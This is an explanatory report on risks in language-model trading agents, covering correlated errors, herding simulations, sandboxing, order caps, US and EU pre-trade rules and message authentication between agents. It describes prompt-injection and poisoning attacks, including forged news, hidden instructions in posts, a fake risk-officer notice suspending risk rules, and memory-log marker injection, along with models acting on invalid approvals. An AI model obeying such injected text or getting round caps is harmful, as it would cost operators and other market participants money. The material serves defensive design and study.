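Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined whether mistakes by different agents cancel out. They split each agent's trade into a response to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. If *N* agents have remainders with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average remainder is:

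*(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²*

Only the first term shrinks as more agents join, so correlated agents keep pushing the price in the same direction however many there are.

Ross and colleagues then gave seven models 64 trading scenarios each. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 could not be averaged away, so adding more agents could remove only about half of it. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

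The finding about capability rests on 21 pairs of only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes random variation that would make real agents differ. The remainder includes reasonable responses to price trends and analysts' opinions, so it isn't always a mistake.

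Their market simulation, which shows the effects correlated trades can have, has one share whose true value rises from $100 to $120 and later falls to $90. Language-model agents receive a noisy estimate of that value and trade alongside "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. When the agents read harmless, mixed commentary, they kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders did.

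Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When language-model agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of the agents' orders moved the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with 100% under harmless commentary.

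This is a severe test because every agent read the comments in every round, and no value traders ignored them and bought the underpriced shares. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so they resembled injected instructions as well as false news. Each condition had three runs, each with a single model, so the results don't show how a mixture of models would behave. The experiment does show that agents which improve prices when their information is good can distort them badly when they all read the same false information.

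*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes, though it is not about finance. It compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on rating job applicants. For the questions, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
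|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

The 60% figure comes from the smaller set, although it is often quoted alongside the total of 350 models. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because a good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong answer. The study is good evidence that changing suppliers doesn't guarantee independent judgement, but it can't show how often two trading agents will sell together, since an exam also has no prices or losses.

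Herding can also arise without shared news. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin that gives its authors' own views, describes a simulation in which investors in a fund each decide whether to stay or withdraw their money. If too many withdraw, the fund can fail even though its investments are sound.

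Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. They all redeemed, even when the fund was strong. Staying sometimes paid nothing because the fund had defaulted, while redeeming always paid a little. Each default lowered the value the program assigned to staying, until it always redeemed and got no further evidence that staying could pay.

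Language-model investors never redeemed their shares when the fund was strong. When it was neither strong nor weak, identical models with identical instructions guessed differently about what the others would do, so some redeemed while others stayed. Giving each one slightly different private information made them act more alike, because it gave them a reason to prefer one guess over another.

The game has no order book, so its results don't translate directly into price falls. Still, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) also found coordination failures across seven leading language models in simulated bank runs and similar situations. Changing the rules of interaction helped some models much more than others.

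### Evidence that diverse agents dampen shocks

Several experiments suggest the opposite. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a study in which Hansen and Lee took a herding experiment first run on financial professionals and repeated it with language models. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders ignore what they know and copy those before them, appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

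That is encouraging where agents hold different information. It offers less protection against a false headline, because agents that have all read the same report can each trust their own information and still all sell.

Experiments on whole markets give mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), when all the traders in a market used the same language model, prices generally stayed closer to the true value than in human markets, though some of these markets still formed a bubble and crashed. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices, and found that language models approached the expected price less well than people did. It also found large differences between model families, which could stop agents from all selling at once.

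*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets* (Sabkha and Jbir, 2025) links wider use of AI to lower financial stress in normal times but stronger collective movements during a crisis. This association can't establish that AI caused either effect, although the pattern resembles the one in Ross and colleagues' simulation.

Wang and Saxena tested diversity more directly by mixing their three models in one market. A sell program that lowered the price by 9.2% on its own caused a fall of 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents were also trading. With a mixture of the three models, the fall was only 12.8%, because a price drop alone doesn't make Luna sell. The mixture gave almost no protection against the false headline, since all three models usually sell in response to it.

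Changing the agents' instructions also had mixed effects. When Wang and Saxena told some agents to act as long-term savers or value investors, those agents held their shares after the headline, so it took more agents to cause a crash. But the same test included momentum traders, which follow price trends, and these made Luna's agents sell into a falling market for the first time.

Counting models or suppliers is a poor way to measure the diversity of a firm's trading agents. The firm can learn more by giving all of them the same invented headline and sudden price fall, then recording how many sell and how much. If they all sell, the firm should estimate their effect on the market from their combined position, because treating each agent separately would understate the damage.

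## Isolating each agent and capping its orders

Isolation limits what a compromised agent can reach, and caps limit how much it can trade. Isolation has to come first, because a cap works only if every order is checked against it. An agent that holds the broker login can bypass the cap, and an agent that can run code on the machine enforcing the cap may be able to change it.

Neither isolation nor an order cap requires the operator to know what went wrong. A cap of $25,000 per order blocks an oversized order whether it came from a misplaced decimal point or a planted instruction. The agents' combined orders also need a cap, because many uncompromised agents can make the same mistake.

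### A sandbox for model-written code

Some trading agents write small programs and immediately run them, for example to search hundreds of companies for falling debt. Wang and Saxena found two published designs that do this on the operator's own machine without a sandbox. In ContestTrade, the default tool for choosing stocks runs Python code from the model's reply inside the main program, with access to the same files and passwords. FinRobot's default assistants also run the model's code directly, without a person's approval. The model that writes the code also reads news and social-media posts, so an attacker could plant a headline that leads the model to write and run malicious code on the operator's machine.

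A safer design gives each agent its own process, with its own user account on the computer, and runs model-written code in a separate sandbox:

1. The desk starts a fresh sandbox with no network connection, no credentials and no access to other files.
2. It copies in only the data that the code needs, such as a table of prices.
3. It runs the code with a limit on time and memory.
4. It accepts a result only in the expected format, such as a list of stock symbols with a number beside each.
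5. It deletes the sandbox.

Isolating the code an agent runs confines injected code that tries to steal a key, rewrite another agent's memory or raise a cap. It also delays every run and is less convenient, because the code can no longer fetch fresh data itself.

Code in a perfectly sealed sandbox can still return a false result, such as a list with the attacker's stock at the top. Sandboxes also fail when they share an outside resource. In an OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A desk should therefore list everything that two sandboxes can both write to, including caches, logs and software stores, and give each sandbox its own copy where possible.

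### Separate accounts and narrow keys

The first gap in the example desk's threat model is that the trader agent holds the broker login and can bypass the risk agent.

Wang and Saxena recommend giving analysts read-only access and a separate component permission to place orders. The desk can go further by taking the order key away from its language models and giving it to a policy engine, which is rule-based software that allows or blocks orders without using a language model.

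| Component | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| News agent | News, company filings, social media | Write reports |
| Data agent | The supplier's prices and company figures | Write reports |
| Trader agent | Reports and the broker's record of positions | Propose orders |
| Risk agent | Proposals and the broker's record of positions | Approve or refuse proposals |
| Policy engine | Proposals, approvals and the broker's records | Send approved orders that are within the caps |

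The policy engine reads a few fixed fields in each proposal, such as the stock, the direction, the number of shares and the price. It ignores the written reasons, so an attacker can't use them to get an exception. A compromised news agent can still mislead the trader agent, but it can't place an order or look at the account. Someone who steals the data agent's key can access only prices.

This arrangement has two drawbacks. If the policy engine breaks down, the desk can't trade, even to sell a position that is losing money. The engine's key also becomes the most valuable thing to steal. The desk should run the policy engine on a separate machine and, if the broker offers the option, have the broker reject requests from any other network address.

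Keys can also leak without a break-in. Wang and Saxena found that when FinRobot fails to download a company filing, one of its tools gives the model the full error message, including a web address that contains the access token. FinAgent prints its market-data key to the program's output, which many systems save in a log. A model that has read a key may repeat it in a report or a public post. The program that calls the tool should withhold the key from the model and return only a short message such as "download failed".

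Sub-accounts limit how much money a single agent can lose. Suppose the desk expands to five trader agents and divides its $1 million in cash equally among five sub-accounts. The policy engine holds a separate key for each. If the broker has switched off borrowing, a compromised agent can spend only its own $200,000 and whatever it raises by selling shares in the same sub-account. The operator can also cancel one key and leave the other four agents running.

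The broker should also switch off short selling. An account that can't sell short would have rejected the orders that caused the worst loss in TradeTrap, even if the agent was wrong about its holdings.

Splitting the account leaves cash idle in one sub-account while an agent in another could use it. Two agents may also trade in opposite directions and pay the trading costs twice. The separation fails if the broker treats all five sub-accounts as security for one another's debts, so the desk needs to check the contract. Separate sub-accounts also don't protect the agents from one another's effect on prices. If one agent dumps a stock, the other four lose money on any shares of it they hold.

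### Checks before anything enters memory

Wang and Saxena audited seven code releases and found that four of them, FinMem, FinAgent, FinRobot and TradingAgents, reuse saved memory without checking it. FinMem and FinAgent load this memory with pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens the file. Someone who can alter the memory file can therefore take over the program without misleading the model.

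TradingAgents has a subtler weakness in how it logs past decisions. It adds the model's text to the log and separates entries with a marker that the model can also write. If injected text makes the model write that marker, the log gains a decision that was never made and a false lesson from it, which the agent reads in later runs. The attack on ElizaOS by Patlan and colleagues also worked because the agent treated a stored message as a genuine record.

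The example desk can prevent much of this by treating three kinds of entry differently:

- **Trades and positions** come from the broker's confirmations. The policy engine writes them, and no agent can edit them.
- **Outside text** goes into a separate store, with its source, the time and the name of the agent that saved it. A plain data format keeps the text in its own field, so that no wording can start a new entry.
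- **Lessons and standing instructions** wait in quarantine until somebody has checked them against other evidence. Wang and Saxena advise against accepting any lasting instruction on the basis of a single event.

When positions come from the broker, a false memory can no longer mislead the trader and risk agents about what the desk owns. This closes the most dangerous part of the gap that the shared memory left. However, the agents learn more slowly, and a person has to review the quarantine. If nobody reviews it, useful lessons never reach the agents, and the operator will be tempted to switch off the check.

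A memory check based on the source alone would have let in the fake Emulex press release, because a correct source label doesn't make a statement true. New entries can also mislead a language model that screens them. Checks on new entries don't catch bad ones already in memory, so a desk that adds these checks to a running system should rebuild the system's memory from the broker's records.

### Six caps outside the model

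A hard limit is a cap on orders, positions or losses that software enforces outside the language model. The agent can ignore an instruction such as "Never buy more than $25,000 of shares at once", so the policy engine compares the value of each purchase with $25,000 and blocks any that exceed it.

The policy engine has to get its numbers from the broker. If it took prices from the data agent, an attacker who controlled that agent could make a large order look small. The following settings are invented examples for the desk with five trader agents, each placing about four $20,000 orders a day.

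| Cap | Setting | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | $25,000 | A $200,000 order caused by a misplaced decimal point | A series of smaller orders |
| Price collar | Within 0.5% of the latest price and 5% of the previous day's close | A sale far below the market price | A bad trade at the market price |
| Order rate | 10 orders a day for each agent | A program stuck in a loop | A few harmful orders |
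| Position | $40,000 in one stock for each agent | A slow build-up in the attacker's stock | Bad positions in several stocks |
| Daily loss | $6,000 for each agent, or 3% of its money | Further trading after a run of losses | A single sudden loss above the cap |
| Total across agents | $80,000 in one stock | Five agents that all buy the same stock | Purchases by other firms' agents |

Each cap makes up for a weakness in another. Without a cap on the order rate, an agent could split a $200,000 order into eight orders of $25,000 to get around the cap on order size. With all the caps in place, an attacker who controls one agent's proposals can send at most $250,000 of orders in a day and never hold more than $40,000 of any one stock.

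A price collar rejects orders whose price is too far from a reference price. A market order has no stated price, so the policy engine should turn it into a limit order at the edge of the collar. In the order book from the first section, a market order to sell 1,000 shares pushed the best bid from $20.00 to $19.50. With a 0.5% collar, the agent would sell only at $19.90 or more. It would sell 500 shares, the other 500 would remain in the book, and the best bid would fall only to $19.80.

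A collar tied only to the latest price moves with the market. If each sale lowers the price by 0.4%, ten sales can lower it by almost 4% without breaking the rule. The second reference price, the previous day's close, limits this drift. It also blocks reasonable trades on days when news moves a stock by more than 5%, and a person then has to decide whether to widen the collar.

The policy engine can also detect some false data if every proposal has to state the price the agent expects, which the engine can compare with the broker's price. This check would have rejected the purchases that TradeTrap's fake price server prompted, but it wouldn't catch a false report about a company's profits.

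A sensible cap on an agent's order rate depends on its normal behaviour. A cap of two or three times the usual rate would have stopped most of the trades made by the TradeTrap agent whose instructions were rewritten.

The daily loss should include the current value of every holding, because the cash balance alone can be misleading. When an agent reaches its loss cap, the policy engine should block new orders but leave existing positions alone, since automatic selling by many agents can deepen a fall. The loss cap may halt several sound agents when the whole market drops. It also misses manipulation that has been profitable so far, but a position cap can stop such manipulation much earlier.

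Wang and Saxena suggest additions, including a ban on market orders outside normal trading hours, smaller positions in volatile markets, and a second approval for large or urgent orders. The second approval helps only if it is based on different information, because two agents that read the same forged article are likely to agree.

### Pre-trade rules in the United States and the European Union

Conventional trading firms already have to check orders before sending them. In the United States, the main requirement is Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which requires these brokers to establish, document and maintain controls that systematically limit financial exposure.

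The broker sets credit or capital limits in advance and rejects any order that would exceed them. It must also reject orders outside set limits on price or size, and orders that appear to be accidental duplicates. *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, says the rule is meant to protect other market participants and "the integrity of trading on the securities markets", as well as the broker's own finances. The broker tests its controls periodically and its chief executive certifies them every year, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*.

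A customer generally can't take over these checks. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff guidance allowed a broker to hand specific regulatory controls to a customer only if the customer is a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them, and isn't trading for its own account. The owner of a trading agent would rarely meet all three conditions.

The rule may not cover every order from a private investor. Nasdaq's reprint of the rule, *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, defines market access as access to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading venue that isn't a registered exchange). Some brokers send orders to a trading firm that fills them itself. On a plain reading, the definition excludes these orders unless the firm passes them on to an exchange or alternative trading system. A desk should ask its broker which checks apply on each route.

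The European rules are more detailed, and they apply directly to investment firms that use trading algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires a firm to set limits before it puts an algorithm into use. These cover how many financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and how many trading venues it uses. Article 15 then requires the following checks on orders:

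- Price collars apply to each order and to orders over a set period.
- Caps on value and volume keep unusually large orders out of the order book.
- A message cap limits how often the firm can submit, change or cancel orders.
- A counter tracks how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Permission checks block a trader's orders in instruments that the trader isn't allowed to trade.
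- Risk checks block orders that would endanger the firm's own risk limits.

A firm must count every order towards its limits as soon as the order is sent. If the policy engine counted only completed trades, all five trader agents could send orders for the same stock before the first trade appeared in the total.

RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk-management function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it. At the example desk, that individual should be the operator. If the risk agent could grant exceptions, an attacker who misled it would get past every cap.

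A briefing on algorithmic trading from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), also discusses the growing use of AI. The law firm Linklaters reports in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* that the briefing covers hard and soft blocks and draws on a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block usually holds it until somebody confirms it. A soft block is useless if the trading agent can confirm its own orders.

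European law adds checks further along an order's route. Some firms offer direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders under the firm's own trading code. Under the European Commission's regulation, those orders must always pass through the firm's own controls, and only the firm may change the limits. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, also requires trading venues to run price collars and caps on order value and volume.

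An order can pass several sets of checks, none of which protects the agent's owner. A credit limit protects the broker from a customer who can't pay. A customer who buys with their own cash creates little credit risk, so an agent could spend an entire account on one worthless stock without breaching that limit. The owner has to add position and loss caps to prevent this.

### Setting a cap from price impact

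RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their risk limits as the effect of their orders changes with price and liquidity, but it gives no formula. The price rule from Wang and Saxena's simulated market, in which steady selling of *r* shares a second lowers the price by *r*/80 dollars, offers one way to calculate a cap. If the desk wants to keep the effect on a $100 share below 0.5%, or $0.50, the most the agent can sell is:

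*r = 80 × 0.50 = 40 shares a second*

A separate limit applies to each order. If each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, selling 0.50 ÷ 0.0004 = 1,250 shares lowers it by $0.50.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on the period over which the policy engine counts shares. If a cap of 40 shares a second is counted as 2,400 a minute, an agent could sell all 2,400 at once, which would lower the price by $0.96. Counting second by second prevents this, but it also blocks a harmless order for 200 shares, which would move the price by only $0.08.

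A running total allows larger orders while still limiting their combined effect. For each stock, the policy engine adds the shares the agent sells, subtracts those it buys, and shrinks the total by 3.2% every second, the rate at which the simulated price recovers. It blocks any sale that would take the total above 1,250 and any purchase that would take it below −1,250. An agent can sell 1,250 shares at once or 40 a second indefinitely, since 3.2% of 1,250 is 40.

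The right numbers depend on the stock and on the state of the market.

| Market | Steady selling for a 0.5% effect | Single order for a 0.5% effect |
|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 40 shares a second | 1,250 shares |
| Ten times deeper | 400 shares a second | 12,500 shares |
| Ten times thinner | 4 shares a second | 125 shares |
| Half the value traders gone | 20 shares a second | 1,250 shares |
| Price impact five times higher | 40 shares a second | 250 shares |

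The last two rows describe a market under stress, when a cap based on an ordinary day is too loose. A real desk can only estimate price impact from recent trades and the order book, so it should set its cap well below the calculated value and lower it when volatility rises.

A cap based on price impact protects other participants much better than it protects the desk. At 40 shares a second, a trader agent could spend its $200,000 in less than a minute. The position cap is much tighter than the price-impact cap in this market. Selling the largest permitted holding, 400 shares at $100, moves the price by 16 cents. In a stock ten times thinner, the same sale would move the price by $1.60, so the desk needs the lower cap of 125 shares there.

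### Many agents within their caps

If ten agents each sell 40 shares a second, every agent is within its cap, but together they sell 400, which is enough to push the simulated price down by 5%. That is the level at which Wang and Saxena count a fall as a flash crash.

Hundreds of agents selling together can push the price down while each stays far below its cap. Suppose 200 agents each hold 300 shares and sell 2 a second. One agent alone would lower the price by 2.5 cents and use a twentieth of its allowance. Together they would sell 400 shares a second for two and a half minutes, long enough for the price to fall by nearly 5%. A policy engine that checks each agent separately would approve every order.

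The owner of all 200 agents could keep their combined effect below 0.5% by dividing the safe total equally. Each agent could then sell at most one share every five seconds, so selling its 300 shares would take 25 minutes. This is safe but wasteful, because an agent would have to wait even when the other 199 were idle.

A shared allowance of 40 shares a second avoids the wait, but one faulty agent could use all of it and prevent the others from selling. The owner can also cap each agent at 10 shares a second within the shared 40, so that no agent can use more than a quarter of it. When many agents want to sell at once, some still have to wait. The owner may lose money because of this, but accepts that in exchange for a smaller effect on everyone else in the market.

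If the 200 agents belong to 200 people, no owner can limit their combined orders, but their broker can if they all use the same one. The European Commission's regulation requires providers of direct electronic access to be able to block orders that breach risk limits for a single client, a group of clients or a particular instrument. A broker could use the same kind of control to cap the combined selling of its customers' trading agents in a thinly traded stock.

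That would raise a question of fairness, because the broker would be stopping some customers from selling while the price falls. It also wouldn't help if the agents used many brokers. The exchange receives all their orders, but its caps on order value and volume apply to one order at a time, so 200 small orders would pass. Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 sets a numerical limit on the combined price effect of agents with different owners.

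### What published designs contain

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic trading designs against a checklist, based on what each paper describes. The table shows the ratings most relevant to isolation and caps.

| Criterion | No credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Resisting misuse of tools | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Protecting memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Containing an agent that has become an attacker | 6 | 7 | 2 |

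The six designs with partial credit for containing losses mostly leave the decision to a model or act too late. ContestTrade, for example, lowers a losing agent's rank after the losses have occurred. None of the 15 papers describes fixed position limits that the model can't override.

The designs in the table get full credit only where they leave out the exposed feature. MarketSenseAI, for example, gets full credit for memory because it has no long-term memory that an attacker could poison. Leaving out a feature is often the easiest form of isolation, so an analyst agent that works well without memory or live tools shouldn't have them.

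None of the seven audited code releases enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a limit on drawdown (the largest fall below a reference value in a stated period) outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the model fills in the stop-loss as a field when it writes its report. FinAgent's code includes a stop-loss strategy but never calls it.

Papers can also describe protections that users of the released code don't get. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. FinMem's risk-averse mode exists in the code but is inactive.

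Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much of the audit, in three separate runs for each release, and the runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. It was given the papers' ratings beforehand, which may have influenced its judgement. When Wang and Saxena also had a language model rate the papers, it disagreed with the human raters on 53% of judgements, so the exact number of partial credits deserves little weight. The simpler findings are more reliable because a code search that used no language model confirmed that no release connects to a broker and located the unsandboxed code in ContestTrade.

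The missing connection is also the main reason to use these results cautiously. Research code that can't place an order doesn't need an order cap to be safe, and a firm that deploys it may add every control described above. A rating of no credit means only that the paper doesn't show a control, and a running system may still have one. Wang and Saxena conclude that the designs fall below the standard for conventional trading algorithms. That describes the designs fairly, but the legal duties fall on the brokers and firms that connect them to a market.

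The practical risk is that a developer can link TradingAgents' output to a broker account without adding any caps, and the project has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where its code is published. It is safer to treat the output of such a design as a proposal and send it to a policy engine. Before using real money, the developer should try to break each cap, for example by submitting an oversized order with the risk agent's approval and by trying to place an order with an analyst's key. The policy engine or the broker should refuse both, because a cap enforced only by a language model isn't a hard limit.

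## Treating messages between agents as untrusted

Order caps limit how much a misled agent can trade, but they don't stop one agent from misleading another. At the example desk, a forged article can still reach the trader agent as a report from the news agent.

### A genuine signature on a false report

An agent can sign a message with a key that only it holds, which lets the receiver verify who sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way. If the news agent bases a report on a forged article, the report will be false but its signature will still be valid.

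*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a false claim that someone has approved a $100 expense. The paper separates the powers to deliver a message, sign an approval and request the payment, which a system can give to different agents. Software at the payment tool then checks that the signatures are genuine, are recent, refer to this exact payment and come from enough different signers.

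The "authority cut" is the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim past this check. It is one if a single signature is enough and two if the rule requires two of three signers. These numbers hold only if each signer controls its own key and honest signers never sign false claims. The second condition is hard to meet on a trading desk. If three analyst agents read the same forged article, they may all sign the false claim in good faith, and the attacker then satisfies a two-of-three rule without stealing a key.

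Zhu and colleagues tested how models behave when the proof of approval is invalid. Nemotron 3 Super still requested the action in 52.1% of trials, and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool's fixed check blocked every request, as its design guarantees. In a separate test on Llama alone, a false claim passed the check because it carried valid signatures from compromised signers.

Telling a model that a message is authenticated can also make it too trusting. In one experiment, an authenticated message from a sender with delegated authority made Claude Sonnet 5 choose to act on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. Both models also chose to act on true claims more often, by about as much, so they had become more willing to act but no better at recognising falsehoods.

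A later experiment gave the models only the sender's verified identity, and the effect did not recur. Claude never acted on the false claims, Llama nearly always did, and Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero. Because models react so differently to such labels, ordinary software should reject any message without a valid signature.

### A policy engine between sender and receiver

Wang and Saxena recommend that a policy engine handle all messages between agents. They cite an experiment in which malicious web content made multi-agent systems run an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, even when no individual agent was susceptible to prompt injection. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed this weakness.

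The example desk already has a policy engine that checks orders. It can check messages too, provided that the agents have no other way to reach one another, such as a group chat or a shared file. The desk could allow four types of message:

| Message type | From | To | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event report | News agent | Trader agent; risk agent, without the quotation | Stock, event from a fixed list, time, source, quotation |
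| Price report | Data agent | Trader agent, risk agent | Stock, price or company figure, time, supplier |
| Proposal | Trader agent | Risk agent, policy engine | Stock, direction, number of shares, price, reports used |
| Decision | Risk agent | Policy engine | Proposal number, approve or refuse |

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in its general model of a trading system. Every message has an identifier, a sender, a receiver, a type, content and a time, and the system delivers only messages of a known type. At the example desk, a compromised news agent could write "approved" in a report, but it would have no effect because the policy engine accepts decisions only from the risk agent.

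For each message, the policy engine would take these steps:

1. It verifies the sender and checks that this agent may send this type of message to this receiver.
2. It rejects messages that are too old, lack a field or contain a value outside the permitted range.
3. It looks up the source in the desk's store of saved articles and confirms that the quotation appears there.
4. It adds a record of where the claim came from.
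5. It delivers the message only to the agents on the list and marks any quoted text as data.

The third step catches an agent that invents a source, but a forged article will pass because the quotation really does appear in it.

Marking text as data is the weakest of these steps, because a language model processes data and instructions in the same way and may follow instructions contained in the data. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes LLM labelling, which tags messages between agents and reduces the spread of injected instructions but does not eliminate it.

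Withholding the text is more reliable. The risk agent can compare a proposal with the desk's positions without reading the article or the trader agent's reasons, so an instruction hidden in the quotation never reaches it. However, fixed fields lose detail. An event report may contain only "trial failed" when the drug failed at one dose and worked at another. The desk in the table therefore lets the trader agent read the quotation but withholds it from the risk agent.

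### Counting origins instead of messengers

Corroboration means requiring a second, independent source before acting on a report. It depends on provenance, a record of where each claim came from. None of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed combines the two.

If the news agent finds a story on five websites that all copied it from one press release, counting websites gives five sources even though the story has only one origin. Wang and Saxena point out that shared wire services and coordinated posting make sources dependent on one another, so an attacker who controls one hub may control the majority of sources. They list designing a rule that counts independent origins as an open problem.

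Until someone solves it, the desk can use a cruder rule and treat stories with the same wording or unusual figures as copies unless it can trace them to separate origins. For news about a company, it also requires a source that the first publisher doesn't control, such as the company's filing with the regulator. If the desk finds no second origin, it alerts the operator and doesn't trade. Wang and Saxena give similar advice and suggest stricter confirmation before and after normal trading hours, when markets are thinner.

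Corroboration takes time, and if the trial really did fail, other participants will sell while the desk waits, so the desk will get a lower price. The desk loses money this way whenever a story is true, and the rule helps only when one is false. A compromise is to let an agent sell a small part of a holding based on one source, but require two for a larger sale or any purchase.

As with a second approval, agreement among the desk's own agents counts only if they used different sources.

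### How often attacks changed the decision

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attack on one agent changes the whole system's decision. The system tested used the roles from TradingAgents, and its risk manager made the final decision. Each day it decided whether to buy, sell or hold each of five assets: Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin. The test covered 61 trading days from January to March 2026, after the models' training data ended, and produced 305 decisions for each attack.

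An attack succeeded if it changed the decision to the one the attacker wanted. Na and colleagues excluded days on which the system would have made that decision anyway. For an attacker who wants the system to sell:

*attack success rate = decisions changed to "sell" ÷ decisions that were not "sell" without the attack*

This left 225 decisions for attacks that aimed at selling and 183 for those that aimed at buying.

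| Attack | Compromised role | Success, selling | Success, buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged articles, 10% of the news | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Hidden instructions in 10% of posts | Social-media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Instructions to argue the attacker's side | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Instructions to reverse the analysts' advice | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| False order to suspend the risk rules | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

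The trader rates have smaller denominators, 122 and 80, because advice to hold has no opposite. All these tests used GPT-4.1.

Na and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank the roles, because the attacks differ in method and in the access they need. Anyone who can publish online could plant a forged article, but the attacks on the researcher, trader and risk manager require access to the agent's prompt. The attack on the risk manager added a fake notice from the chief risk officer that suspended the usual rules and specified the decision. No other agent reviewed the result, so the earlier analysis and debate offered no protection.

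At the example desk, a compromised risk agent could approve a bad proposal but not create one, and the order caps would still apply.

The attack's success rose much more slowly than the share of forged news. Its average success rate at prompting purchases was 19.1% when 10% of articles were forged, 28.4% at 40% and 30.6% at 80%. Results varied widely between assets. With 10% forged news, the attack prompted purchases on 4.9% of eligible days for Tesla and 54.5% for Microsoft, although Microsoft had only 22 such days.

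Small differences in success rate between attacks mean little. When Na and colleagues repeated their GPT-4.1 tests three times on 50 of the decisions, the rates differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points between runs.

### Voting, revision and a single decision-maker

Na and colleagues also tested whether the way reports travel through the system affects its resistance to attack. They kept three analysts, who covered market data, social media and news, and connected them in four ways:

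- **Majority vote.** Each analyst votes, and no further agent makes the decision.
- **Peer revision.** The analysts revise their reports after reading one another's, and the system then averages the results.
- **Chain.** The reports pass from one agent to the next before the final decision.
- **Single decision-maker.** One agent reads all three reports and decides.

The table gives the attack success rate when one analyst is compromised. The attacks on the news and social-media analysts used forged articles and hidden instructions, while the attack on the market analyst changed that analyst's objective.

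| Model and attacker's aim | Compromised analyst | Majority vote | Peer revision | Chain | Single decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | News | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, sell | Social media | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, sell | Market | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | News | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | Social media | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
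| GPT-4.1, buy | Market | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3, sell | News | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3, sell | Social media | 11.3% | 15.5% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3, sell | Market | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3, buy | News | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3, buy | Social media | 68.6% | 85.7% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3, buy | Market | 68.2% | 40.4% | 51.8% | 93.9% |

When the attacker wanted GPT-4.1 to buy, voting was the weakest structure against forged news and hidden instructions, although it looks like an excellent defence in the first three rows. A majority of three needs two votes, and on 44.6% of the eligible days an uncompromised analyst had already voted to buy, so the attacker needed only one more. When the attacker controlled a second analyst as well, the success rate rose to 68.7% for both news and social media.

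Another, less flattering reason for the low selling rates is that the voting version of GPT-4.1 hardly ever trades, which makes it difficult to push into a sale. Without an attack, it chose to hold in 293 of 305 cases because its analysts rarely agreed on anything else.

A desk could require all three analysts to agree on a large trade. One compromised analyst could then cause such a trade only if the other two would have approved it anyway. But the same analyst could block every large trade, including an urgent sale, so the operator would need a way to overrule it.

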